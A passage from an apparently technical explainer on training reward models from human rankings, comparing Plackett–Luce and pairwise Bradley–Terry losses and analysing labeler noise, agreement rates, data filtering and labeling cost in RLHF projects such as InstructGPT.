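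$$P(1 \succ 2 \succ \dots \succ K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{t=j}^{K} e^{r_t}},$$

where $r_j$ is the score of the item in position $j$. With two items, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The ranking of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ works out as follows.

| Choice | Remaining items | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | $A$, $B$, $C$, $D$ | 0.644 |
| $B$ | $B$, $C$, $D$ | 0.665 |
| $C$ | $C$, $D$ | 0.731 |
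| $D$ | $D$ | 1 |

Multiplying these gives 0.313, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that, 1.161.

The same ranking contains six pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives the labeler's answer a probability of 0.731 in the three pairs whose scores differ by 1, 0.881 in the two that differ by 2, and 0.953 in the one that differs by 3. The six losses add up to 1.242, so their mean is 0.207. That mean is per pair, while 1.161 is the loss for the whole ranking, so the smaller number doesn't mean a better fit.

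Multiplying the six pair probabilities gives 0.289, which is not the probability of the ranking under either model, because the multiplication treats the pairs as separate judgments. The order of $A$ and $C$ already follows from their places on either side of $B$, but the product still includes a factor of 0.881 for it. Separate judgments can also contradict each other. Of the 64 possible sets of answers, only 24 form a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as $A$ beating $B$, $B$ beating $C$ and $C$ beating $A$. With these scores, the contradictory sets have 28% of the total probability, although a labeler who sorts a list can never produce one. Excluding them and rescaling the rest gives 0.400, which still differs from 0.313, so the pairs imply a different model of how people rank.

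Training on extracted pairs can still lead to the right scores. In the Plackett–Luce model, the probability that $A$ ranks above $C$ depends only on the scores of those two items and equals the Bradley–Terry probability. The pair method therefore models each pair correctly. Its only error is treating the pairs as independent, which misjudges how much evidence a ranking contains.

The two losses move the scores differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each completion's score up or down in the example. The pair losses are summed to make the sizes comparable.

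| Completion | Plackett–Luce | Sum of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | +0.36 | +0.44 |
| $B$ | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| $C$ | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| $D$ | −0.39 | −0.44 |

The pair loss treats the top and bottom of the list alike, but Plackett–Luce treats them differently because it assumes that the labeler works from the best item down. It may therefore describe a labeler less well if they start by eliminating the worst answers.

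Neither method uses the size of the gaps in quality, because a ranking doesn't record them. In *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) criticise pairwise training of image generators for ignoring these gaps and for discarding all but two of the candidate images. They train instead on a reward model's scores for the whole group. The second criticism applies only to methods that keep one winner and one loser, since extracting every pair keeps all the candidates.

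### What theory predicts

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared the two methods mathematically in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assumed that labelers follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For a language model, the assumption about the reward amounts to training only the last layer, whereas OpenAI trained the whole network. Under these assumptions, both methods' estimates approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows. The whole-list method is asymptotically more efficient, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the true weights.

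They do not put the size of this advantage in plain numbers, but their formulas give it for a simple case. If $K$ items are equally good and each has its own score, the ratio of the variances is

$$\frac{\text{variance from pairs}}{\text{variance from whole lists}} = \frac{4(K+1)(K-H_K)}{3K(K-1)}, \qquad H_K = 1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K.$$

The ratio is 1.065 for rankings of four and 1.143 for rankings of nine, so researchers who extract pairs would need about 7% more rankings of four, or 14% more rankings of nine, to estimate the scores equally well. In this case the ratio never exceeds 4/3, however long the lists are, but it may differ when the items vary in quality.

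Zhu and colleagues checked the prediction in a simulation with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. The whole-list method had the smaller error with both four and nine items, and the gap was larger with nine. For a fixed number of rankings, however, their guarantee for the whole-list method is weaker than the one for pairs by a factor that grows with the square of $K$, which they attribute to a loose proof. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) similarly object in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* that the guarantees in earlier work do not improve as lists get longer, and can even get worse, although longer lists contain more information.

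Statisticians also extract pairs for speed. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) presents the choice of pairs as a trade-off between running time and statistical efficiency. That trade-off mostly disappears for a large reward model, because both losses need one run of the network per completion, and the arithmetic on nine scores takes negligible time by comparison.

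A more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four actions in which a policy that always takes the highest-scored action falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. This happens because the data rarely cover one of the actions, so its score is little better than a guess. Lowering the scores of poorly covered actions solves the problem, but switching from pairs to whole lists does not. They see the penalty that keeps a policy close to its original language model as a practical version of lowering those scores.

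### Rankings with gaps

These results assume a complete ranking. If the ranking is partial, extracting all the pairs and weighting them equally can give the wrong scores even with unlimited data, as *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) explains.

Ties can produce such a ranking. Suppose labelers follow the Plackett–Luce model but only sort the four completions into a better two and a worse two. The program drops the tied pair within each half and extracts the four pairs between the halves. With the scores used above, $A$ should beat $C$ 88.1% of the time. Among the rankings that put $A$ and $C$ in different halves, $A$ wins 92.7% of the time, because $A$ and $C$ often land in the same half when they are close, and the program drops those comparisons. Collecting more data would not correct this overestimate.

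A whole-list model can handle this without bias by adding the probabilities of every order that fits the labeler's answer. For $A$ and $B$ above $C$ and $D$, the total is the probability of picking $A$ and then $B$ plus the probability of picking $B$ and then $A$. This correction is right only if labelers form their groups this way. If a labeler ties two completions because they seem equally good, their answer should be fitted with a model of ties.

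### An experiment with machine-made rankings

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) compared the two losses on tasks in which a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which reads images as well as text, took the place of the labeler. It ranked three, four or five still images at a time by how close each showed the arm to completing the task. Its instructions required a complete order even when the differences were subtle.

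Each run lasted 100,000 simulation steps, divided into 200 rounds. The arm spent the first 18 rounds exploring without any labels. In each of the other 182, the software drew four sets of images at random from everything recorded so far and sent them for ranking, for a total of 728 rankings per run. The reward model then trained on all the rankings collected up to that round, either with the Plackett–Luce loss or with the Bradley–Terry loss on every extracted pair. Katkuri and colleagues repeated each condition five times and tested each final policy on 20 attempts. The table gives the average success rates.

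| Images ranked | Loss | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Plackett–Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| 3 | Extracted pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | Plackett–Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| 4 | Extracted pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | Plackett–Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| 5 | Extracted pairs | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Extracted pairs did better in six of the nine comparisons and averaged 54% overall, against 52% for Plackett–Luce. The only sizeable difference in favour of Plackett–Luce came from ranking five images of the button. Its p-value was 0.045 before correction for the nine comparisons and 0.405 after. Katkuri and colleagues still cautiously take it as a sign that whole-list training helps with longer lists, but one result of this size among nine is weak support.

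The experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the two losses, because results varied so much between repeated runs. With four images of the door, the five Plackett–Luce policies succeeded 0%, 10%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the time, a spread that would hide an advantage of the size that theory suggests. Each run also ranked images from its own history, so the two losses were never compared on the same data. Fitting both to one fixed set of rankings and testing them on another would have been more sensitive.

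The choice of images seems to have mattered much more than the loss. In a small side experiment on the drawer task, Katkuri and colleagues used Plackett–Luce with one ranking of three images per round. The average success rate over three runs was 27% when the images were drawn at random and 93% when they were chosen from different stages of the task. They also report that Lee and colleagues, whose theory favours longer rankings when the items are well chosen, got better results in practice from extracted pairs than from the Plackett–Luce loss.

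The experiment may have put the extracted pairs at a disadvantage. The published algorithm stores each pair as a separate entry, and the reward model is trained for up to 25 passes over the data, with a fifth held back to decide when to stop. The paper doesn't say whether pairs from the same ranking stayed together. If they didn't, the experiment tested the shuffled version that OpenAI abandoned, and rankings of five, which produce ten pairs each, would have been affected most.

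### From machine labels to human ones

The number of pairs, the computation saved by scoring each completion once and the repetition caused by shuffling all follow from the structure of a list, so they don't depend on who made the rankings. The success-rate comparison is harder to transfer because the labels, items and reward model were all different.

GPT-5.6 Luna judged one visible feature, such as how far the drawer was open, but people ranking written answers may order the middle of the list almost at random. If they do, the Plackett–Luce formula no longer describes their rankings, and the theoretical argument that the whole-list method is the most efficient fails. Katkuri and colleagues had to try several camera positions before the machine rankings were usable, and a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policy. The same machine error can also recur throughout a dataset,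 whereas the mistakes of many human labelers partly average out.

The reward model was also a small image network, while InstructGPT's had six billion parameters and could memorise text far more readily. A fair test would train the same language model with each loss on one set of human rankings, holding out whole prompts. None of the studies described here did this. Until someone does, the grouped pair method is a reasonable default, because it has worked on human rankings at scale and theory predicts only a small disadvantage.

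### Checks for a bad implementation

A program that mishandles rankings can still run and produce scores, so researchers have to test for the mistake. They can use the worked example as a quick check. Given scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 in the right order, the code should return a mean pair loss of 0.207 and a Plackett–Luce loss of 1.161. The two losses should be equal for a ranking of only two items.

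A validation loss that falls and then rises during the first pass is the sign of repeated completions. With about 519 updates, measuring it every 25 or so is enough to see this. The training loss on each new batch should also stay close to the validation loss during the first pass, because a correct program gives the network only new prompts. If the training loss drops well below the validation loss, the network has probably already been trained on those completions.

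Both signs disappear if the validation data contain the same prompts as the training data. This happens when someone extracts the pairs first and then sets some aside at random. If they set aside 10%, a ranking of nine completions has a 98% chance of contributing pairs to both sets, and the reward model can score well on the validation pairs by memorizing rankings. Splitting the data before extracting any pairs prevents this. For InstructGPT, the researchers removed prompts that shared a long opening and then split the rest by customer, so that near-copies of one person's request couldn't end up in both sets.

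Implausibly high accuracy is also a sign of a leak. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their errors are independent, a reward model that isn't given the labeler's identity can predict at most about 84% of individual answers. The actual reward models reached 72.4% for labelers whose other answers were in the training data. A validation accuracy of 90% on such data would almost certainly mean that the model had already been trained on the rankings.

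Lists of different lengths need one more check. Before training, when all the scores are about equal, one ranking contributes the following loss.

| Loss | Ranking of four | Ranking of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over pairs | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Plackett–Luce | 3.18 | 12.80 |
| Sum over pairs | 4.16 | 24.95 |

Summing the pairs, or shuffling them, gives a ranking of nine completions six times the weight of a ranking of four. Plackett–Luce gives it four times the weight, in line with the greater number of possible orders. Averaging gives both rankings the same weight, so each comparison from the ranking of nine counts for a sixth as much as one from the ranking of four. Researchers may have good reasons to let longer lists count for more, but they should make that choice deliberately. If programming prompts came with nine completions and medical ones with four, a summed loss would weight the reward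 model's training toward programming. Recording the total loss separately for each list length shows whether this is happening.

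## Measuring the noise in the answers

If two people compare the same pair of summaries and pick different ones, one of them may have misread a name or pressed the wrong key. Or both may have understood the summaries but wanted different things, such as one preferring brevity and the other completeness. The summaries may also be so similar, or the subject so technical, that both people guessed.

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of slips and guesses, because they partly cancel out. It doesn't resolve real disagreement, since extra answers only show more exactly how people are divided. It also doesn't remove a mistake that many labelers share, such as the preference for copied sentences in OpenAI's 2019 summary experiments. Three checks help distinguish random errors, real disagreement and shared mistakes.

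| Cause | Same person, asked again later | Second labeler | Expert with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Usually corrects it | Usually gives the other answer | Usually gives the other answer |
| Different values | Repeats the answer | May disagree, and keeps disagreeing | Can explain the split but not settle it |
| Question too hard | Changes the answer about half the time | Disagrees about half the time | May find the better item, if there is one |
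| Shared mistake | Repeats it | Makes it too | Gives the other answer |

A labeler who accidentally picks the wrong option in 5% of comparisons will change about 10% of their answers when asked again, on easy and hard pairs alike. A labeler who guesses on hard pairs will change about half of their answers, but only on those pairs. Without repeated questions, an accidental answer can't be distinguished from an unusual preference. OpenAI's published agreement rates for summaries and for InstructGPT measure agreement between different people, so they can't be used to separate the two.

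Letting raters discuss their answers is another way to check for noise. Researchers working with Stiennon and colleagues agreed on 65% to 80% of summary pairs when they judged them separately, depending on the difficulty, and on about 95% of the pairs they had discussed with each other. Discussion can expose misreadings, so much of the original disagreement was probably not about values. But people may also give way to a colleague's opinion.

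### The allowance for random answers

The 10% allowance that Christiano and colleagues made for random answers amounts to a 5% error rate on obvious pairs, because half of the random answers are right by luck. If the plain formula gives an answer probability $P$, the loss with the allowance is

$$L = -\log(0.9P + 0.05) \le -\log 0.05 \approx 3.0.$$

Under the plain formula, the loss from one wrong answer has no upper limit. It is about 10 when the chosen clip scores 10 points lower than the other and about 20 when it scores 20 points lower. With the allowance, it never exceeds 3.0.

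The limit also makes the loss on held-out data more reliable. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the comparisons for each reward model and adjusted the penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Suppose the training loss is 0.2, and 99 held-out comparisons also have a loss of 0.2, but one more, where the person pressed the wrong key, has a loss of 10. The average held-out loss is then 0.298, or 1.49 times the training loss, so one mistake is almost enough to require a stronger penalty. If the limit reduces the loss from that mistake to 3.0, the ratio is 1.14.

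The allowance for accidental answers can mislead when people genuinely disagree. If 80% of answers favour clip $A$, the best-fitting score difference is 1.386 under the plain formula and 1.609 with the allowance, which treats some of the other 20% as accidents. If those answers came from people who preferred $B$, the larger difference exaggerates how much better $A$ is. Once 95% or more of the answers favour $A$, no finite difference fits best, and only the penalty on large weights stops the scores from moving ever further apart.

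### Human labels against error-free ones

The simulated robots and Atari games had a true reward, hidden from the learner, so Christiano and colleagues could measure how much performance dropped when the answers came from people. They compared the true reward earned by policies trained on human answers with that earned by policies trained on error-free answers from their program.

The robot experiments compared 700 human answers with 350, 700 and 1,400 answers from the program. Depending on the task, the human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's, making 700 of them as useful as 350 perfect answers, to equally efficient. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, the human answers worked significantly better. People had been told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn to walk. The true reward also included a bonus for staying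 upright, but that bonus helped less.

On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human answers did as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse. They were often comparable to synthetic answers with 40% fewer labels, or 3,300. Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons:

- Contractors made mistakes.
- Different contractors labeled the same run and were inconsistent with each other.
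- Contractors worked at an uneven pace, so their labels bunched in narrow parts of the game.

The uneven pace affected which clips people judged, so it isn't noise in their answers. A perfect judge working at the same pace would have had the same problem. Christiano and colleagues thought better management of the outsourced work might fix both the pace and the inconsistency between contractors.

A rough calculation shows that mistakes alone could explain the gap. If every answer has the same chance of being wrong, an error rate of 5% reduces the information in a two-way choice from 1 bit to 0.71. At 8% it falls to 0.60, so 5,500 human answers would carry as much information as 3,300 perfect ones, which matches the gap. At 11% it falls to half a bit. These rates are close to the 5% assumed in the allowance. But the calculation ignores that people make more mistakes on close pairs, and the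 experiment did not separate the three causes.

The efficiency figures are also uncertain for any single task. Each human result comes from one run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. On two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short, so those results provide little evidence about contractors.

### Simulated labelers with one fault each

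Researchers can't remove one kind of error from real people's answers and leave the rest. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for preference learning, instead uses simulated labelers, each with a single fault.

| Simulated labeler | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher true reward |
| Stochastic | Picks at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the true reward |
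| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
| Skip | Discards the pair if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The 10% in the "mistake" labeler adds more noise than the 10% of 2017, because reversing a tenth of the answers is the same as answering at random 20% of the time. It turns a probability $P$ into $0.9P + 0.1(1-P)$, or $0.8P + 0.1$. The "stochastic" labeler's noise depends on the unit of the reward. A reward difference of 1 gives the better clip a 73% chance of being chosen, but if a task's rewards are ten times larger, the same pair differs by 10 and the labeler almost never errs.

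Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal labelers, which never name the wrong winner, but often did poorly with the mistake and stochastic labelers. On the harder walking task, which used a four-legged robot, the skip and equal labelers were more useful than the oracle. An oracle must name a winner even when two clips are almost equal, and the reward model then learns to give them different rewards.

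Label smoothing, a common remedy for wrong labels, did not help. It replaces the targets of 1 and 0 with values such as 0.95 and 0.05. This stops the scores from drifting apart without limit, but a wrong label on an obvious pair still produces a gradient of about 0.95. The 2017 allowance for error reduces that gradient to almost nothing. The loss that Lee and colleagues published has no such allowance, so their results don't show whether it would have protected the policies.

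They also found that the most useful queries can be the hardest to answer. On the four-legged robot, with 2,000 queries, policies did best when the software chose pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain, but more of those pairs ended in ties. The simulated labeler always recognised a tie, whereas a person comparing two nearly equal clips may guess, so this way of choosing queries could add more noise with human labelers than in the simulation.

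*RIME* (2024), a training method designed for noisy preferences, uses similar simulated labelers and gives the tie rule in full. Two clips tie if their rewards differ by less than a tenth of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. If that average is 4, a difference of 2 is a clear win, but once the policy improves and the average reaches 40, the same difference is a tie. People may well become choosier in this way, but the one-tenth threshold is a chosen setting and wasn't measured from human behaviour.

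The myopic labeler reduces the weight of each step by 10% for every step that follows it, so the last seven steps of a 50-step clip carry just over half the weight. Most of the other faults produce errors that vary from one answer to the next, but this labeler gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, and a second labeler with the same habit would agree. Researchers could therefore detect this fault only by comparing the labeler's answers with the true reward or with those of someone who watched the whole clip carefully.

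### What an agreement rate of 73% means

Written answers have no true reward, so researchers measure how often people agree. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, whose answers OpenAI did not use for training, agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. In earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues report that when people compared summaries from one model, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time.

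If every pair has a better answer and labelers make independent errors, 72.6% agreement means that each labeler is right about 84% of the time. Two labelers are then both right on 69.9% of pairs and both wrong on 2.7%.

But the same 72.6% would result if everybody agreed on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the other 55%. A perfect reward model would predict 84% of the labelers' answers if the errors are spread evenly, but only 72.6% if the disagreement comes from random choices.

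Let $m$ be the share of labelers who give the more popular answer to a pair. Two labelers agree on that pair with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, and the best possible prediction matches a labeler's answer with probability $m$. When agreement over all pairs averages 72.6%, the best possible accuracy, which is the average of $m$, can be anywhere from 72.6% to 84%. It is 84% if $m$ is the same for every pair, and 72.6% if labelers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. A mixture of these two cases gives a value in between.

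OpenAI's researchers divided the InstructGPT labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the answers from the groups they had trained on and 69.6% of the answers from the group left out. If the labelers' agreement rate is the same on these comparisons, 72.4% could be more than 11 points below the highest accuracy a model could reach, or already at it. Accuracy was only 2.8 points lower for the group left out, so most of what the models learned was common to all the groups, which could include mistakes that every group made.

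Stiennon and colleagues' data help to choose between the two explanations. Where at least three labelers had judged the same pair, taking the most popular answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If each person made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, a vote of three should have raised it to about 78%. If all the disagreement came from random guessing, it would have stayed at 72%, since three guesses predict a researcher's answer no better than one. The result suggests that errors are spread across pairs but doesn't establish it, because the two percentages come without margins of error, and those on similar figures in the study are two to four points.

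The vote doesn't show whether those errors were slips. If 83% of people really preferred one summary and 17% the other, a vote of three would bring the same improvement by outvoting the minority. Stiennon and colleagues also tried leaving out the workers who agreed least with others, but the reward model did not improve.

Pairs with a known answer give a stricter test. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with the smallest possible edits. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, so about one judgment in six went against a deliberate improvement. The larger of two reward models came close to this, scoring the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, but it had a strong bias towards longer texts. When the edit had made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

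### Why agreement rates are hard to compare

The held-out InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other more than the training labelers did, even though they had not taken the screening test OpenAI used to select the training labelers. Higher agreement doesn't mean they were better labelers, since they may have judged easier pairs or shared a simple rule, such as preferring the longer answer.

Difficulty alone can change the agreement rate considerably. Agreement in the summary project ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%, for the most proficient on the easiest. Difficulty also affects how often reward models agree with labelers. On news articles, which none of its training comparisons covered, Stiennon and colleagues' larger model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time. This is lower than the 72.4% for InstructGPT, but nearly the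 same as the 66.9% rate at which labelers agreed with each other on those summaries.

Ties make comparison harder still. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs. They pick the same winner in 50, pick opposite winners in 15 and both declare a tie in 10. In the remaining 25, one declares a tie and the other picks a winner.

| Rule for ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Leave out every pair with a tie | 77% |
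| Treat a tie as a third answer | 60% |
| Give half credit when only one person declares a tie | 72.5% |

Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) gave half credit when only one person was indifferent, and found that people agreed 62.7% of the time on answers from a small language model. Under that rule, people choosing at random among "response 1", "response 2" and "equal" would score 56%, compared with 50% for random choices between two options. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person with the majority of three others, which should give a higher figure than comparing two individuals. A table that lists 62.7% beside 72.6% therefore needs to include the tie rule, the number of people behind each label, and the score expected from guessing.

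### Errors that come together in a ranking

When labelers judge pairs separately, researchers can count cycles in their answers (A over B, B over C, C over A) as a sign of noise, without repeating any questions. If the completions have a true order and each answer is independently right with probability $p$, the expected share of triples that form cycles is $p(1-p)$. This is 13% for a labeler who is right 84% of the time and 25% for one who guesses at random.

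A sorted list can't contain a cycle, so the data look consistent however careless the labeler was. To measure the noise, researchers have to show some completions again, in a new order or as separate pairs, and compare the results.

A ranking of nine completions gives 36 pairs. Putting the best completion last makes 8 of them wrong at once, swapping two neighbours makes 1 wrong, and reading the scale backwards makes all 36 wrong.

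The 2017 allowance treats every comparison as a separate chance for error, so it doesn't fit this kind of mistake. If researchers applied it to the extracted pairs, the one misplaced completion could add as many as eight losses of 3.0, for a total of 24.

Grouped errors also make an agreement rate less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. Suppose two labelers each rank the same 100 sets of nine completions and agree on 72.6% of the 3,600 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be 0.7 points. If the labelers tended to agree or disagree on all the pairs in a set together, it could be as large as 4.5 points, as if there were only 100 observations. The true standard error lies in between, and researchers can estimate it by resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs.

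### When ratings contradict choices

Noise can also depend on the form of the question. Bansal and colleagues asked 13 workers to rate single responses from 1 to 7 and another 13 to choose between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as a third option. Four workers judged each item. The researchers then turned the ratings into choices, with the higher-rated response winning and equal ratings counting as a tie. They also collected ratings and choices from GPT-3.5, a language model, and converted its ratings in the same way.

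The text reports that the two formats disagreed in 58% of comparisons for people and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, but the detailed results give these two figures the other way round.

| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5 (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the choice | 27.5% | 29.7% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the choice | 17.5% | 19.4% |
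| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement between people's ratings and choices comes from ties. A seven-point scale produces many equal ratings, and slightly preferring one of two responses that both deserve a 6 isn't a contradiction. The higher-rated response lost the direct comparison in only 14.2% of pairs. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same response about two-thirds of the time.

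Different people also supplied the ratings and the choices, so ordinary disagreement between people is part of the 59.4%. Under the half-credit rule, the two formats agree 63.1% of the time, almost the same as the 62.7% agreement Bansal and colleagues found between people who all used choices. This comparison is rough because the two figures may combine the four workers' answers differently. Still, the human data give little reason to think that changing the format adds much noise beyond what comes from changing the person.

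GPT-3.5 was used both to rate responses separately and to choose between them, and when both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 38% of the time. This is better evidence that format affects the result, though the study doesn't report how often the model's answers would change if the same format were repeated. Workers' explanations suggest one way format could affect people's judgments. In one case, workers who chose between two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

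The format people used to judge answers also affected which finished system scored higher. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose between answers, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5.3 points and the one trained on choices raised it by 11.2. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively.

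Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation method favours the system trained on the same kind of label. Only half of that conclusion has much support, because with 553 test questions, a gap of 5.9 points is probably real, but a gap of 0.7 points could easily be chance.

### Agreement before and after filtering

The NVIDIA dataset that Wang and colleagues published in 2025 shows much closer agreement between the formats. The average preference between two responses correlated at 0.90 with the difference in their helpfulness ratings. But each annotator rated the two responses just before comparing them, and someone who has given one response a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the second a minute later. To isolate the effect of format, the same people would have to rate and compare the same responses some weeks apart.

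Agreement between annotators was lower. Wang and colleagues measured it with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. This version squares the distance between two grades, so a disagreement of three grades counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

| Data | Kappa |
|---|---|
| All answers | 0.489 |
| The three most similar answers per pair, without pairs on which these still differed widely | 0.843 |
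| The same, without pairs whose average rounded to zero | 0.878 |

The first figure describes the annotators and the last describes the training data. Keeping the most similar answers raises kappa whatever the cause of the disagreement. If five people answer −3, −1, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favor the first response, the filter keeps 2, 2 and 3. The pair then counts as strong agreement, and the answers from the two people who preferred the first response are discarded. This makes the label less noisy if those two made mistakes, but if they valued something else, it removes the evidence of that from the reward model's training data.

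Filtering also leaves easier pairs to test on, so a reward model that predicts 90% of the labels in a filtered set may be no better than one that predicts 72% in an unfiltered set.

No filter of this kind removes an error that most annotators share. In the NVIDIA data, annotators preferred the second response 41.6% of the time and the first 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger language models may have written the second response more often, or that people favoured whatever they had read last. The helpfulness ratings also favoured the second response, by 39.3% to 33.9%, which is consistent with a real difference in quality. But if annotators also read the responses in that order when rating them, the ratings would have the same bias. Showing the responses in reverse order to half of the annotators for each pair would settle the question and require no extra answers.

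## Comparing label efficiency across formats

Label efficiency is how much a reward model or policy improves per unit of human effort. That unit can be a query, a comparison, a minute or a dollar, and the best format may depend on which one is used. For example, a format that reduces noise can still be less efficient per minute if each answer takes much longer to give.

In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, annotators took 419 seconds per query to choose the better answer, and 9% longer when they also marked passages. But each marked query produced an average of 10.4 training pairs, one from the annotator's choice and one for each disliked passage that the language model rewrote. Marking was therefore more than nine times faster per pair. Neither comparison measures how much the trained model improved per hour of annotation. Many of the extra pairs may have added little, since the intermediate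 rewrites brought no significant gain.

### What the projects counted

The table below counts the judgments behind each project in three ways. A best-of-four answer counts as three comparisons.

| Project | Queries | Items shown | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, one robot task | 700 | 1,400 | 700 |
| Christiano and colleagues, one Atari game | 5,500 | 11,000 | 5,500 |
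| Ziegler and colleagues, style of a continuation | 5,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 | 240,000 | 180,000 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, summaries | 64,832 | 129,664 | 64,832 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, InstructGPT | 33,207 | 133,000 to 299,000 | 199,000 to 1.2 million |

InstructGPT used about half as many queries as the 2020 summarization project, but between 3 and 18 times as many comparisons. Its labelers were shown 1 to 2.3 times as many texts, and this count is probably the closest of the three to the actual effort.

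The 2019 totals also include repeats. Ziegler and colleagues gave 5% of the queries to five labelers each, to measure agreement, and counted all of their answers. At that rate, 60,000 answers cover about 50,000 different queries.

Projects may also collect more answers than they need. On the style tasks, 5,000 answers worked about as well as 10,000 or 20,000, while smaller amounts did worse. The results for summaries are erratic. On Reddit posts, labelers preferred the policy trained with 60,000 answers to one trained with 15,000 in 79% of cases, but preferred it to one trained with 30,000 in only 40%. On news articles, the figures were 47% and 62%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labelers is expensive. This variation can evidently hide the effect of doubling or quadrupling the number of answers.

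Stiennon and colleagues measured how reward model accuracy changes with data and model size, training models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out choices by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling model size raised it by about 1.8. Large differences in label efficiency therefore produce small differences in accuracy. On that trend, a format that gave 20% more useful labels per hour would raise accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

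### Hours and money

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. At that speed, 700 answers take 35 to 58 minutes. The researchers report that each experiment with human answers took between 30 minutes and five hours. They also answered queries themselves to teach behaviours that had no built-in score. The Hopper robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 answers in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 answers, and a driver in Enduro learned to keep level with other cars from about 1,300.

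"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that providing 5,000 labels for an Atari run took about five hours, which cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Renting a computer for the day of training cost $25. The paper concludes that further savings in labels would bring diminishing returns, because computing already cost nearly as much as labeling. Halving the labels would have cut the total bill by about 30%.

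Judgments of text take much longer. Stiennon and colleagues report spending thousands of labeler hours on their training set but don't give a time per comparison. If "thousands" means 2,000, the lowest plausible reading, the average is 111 seconds per comparison, including time spent writing interpretations of the summaries. At the minimum wage used for the Atari estimate, 2,000 hours would cost $14,500.

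| Judgment | Seconds | Cost at $7.25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two Atari clips, 2017 | 3–5 | 0.6 to 1 cent |
| Two summaries, 2020 (if 2,000 hours) | 111 | 22 cents |
| Two long answers, 2025 | 419 | 84 cents |

The actual costs were probably higher, since skilled labelers usually earn more than the minimum wage. A format that needed a fifth fewer labels would have saved about $7 on an Atari run and $2,900 on the summaries.

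*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* does not report how much time InstructGPT's labelers saved by ranking completions instead of comparing them in pairs. It gives no times for ranking four or nine completions, or for comparing the same completions in pairs. Even the total labeling hours would not show how long the ranking took, because they would include the time spent rating each completion separately.

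### Clips against whole trajectories

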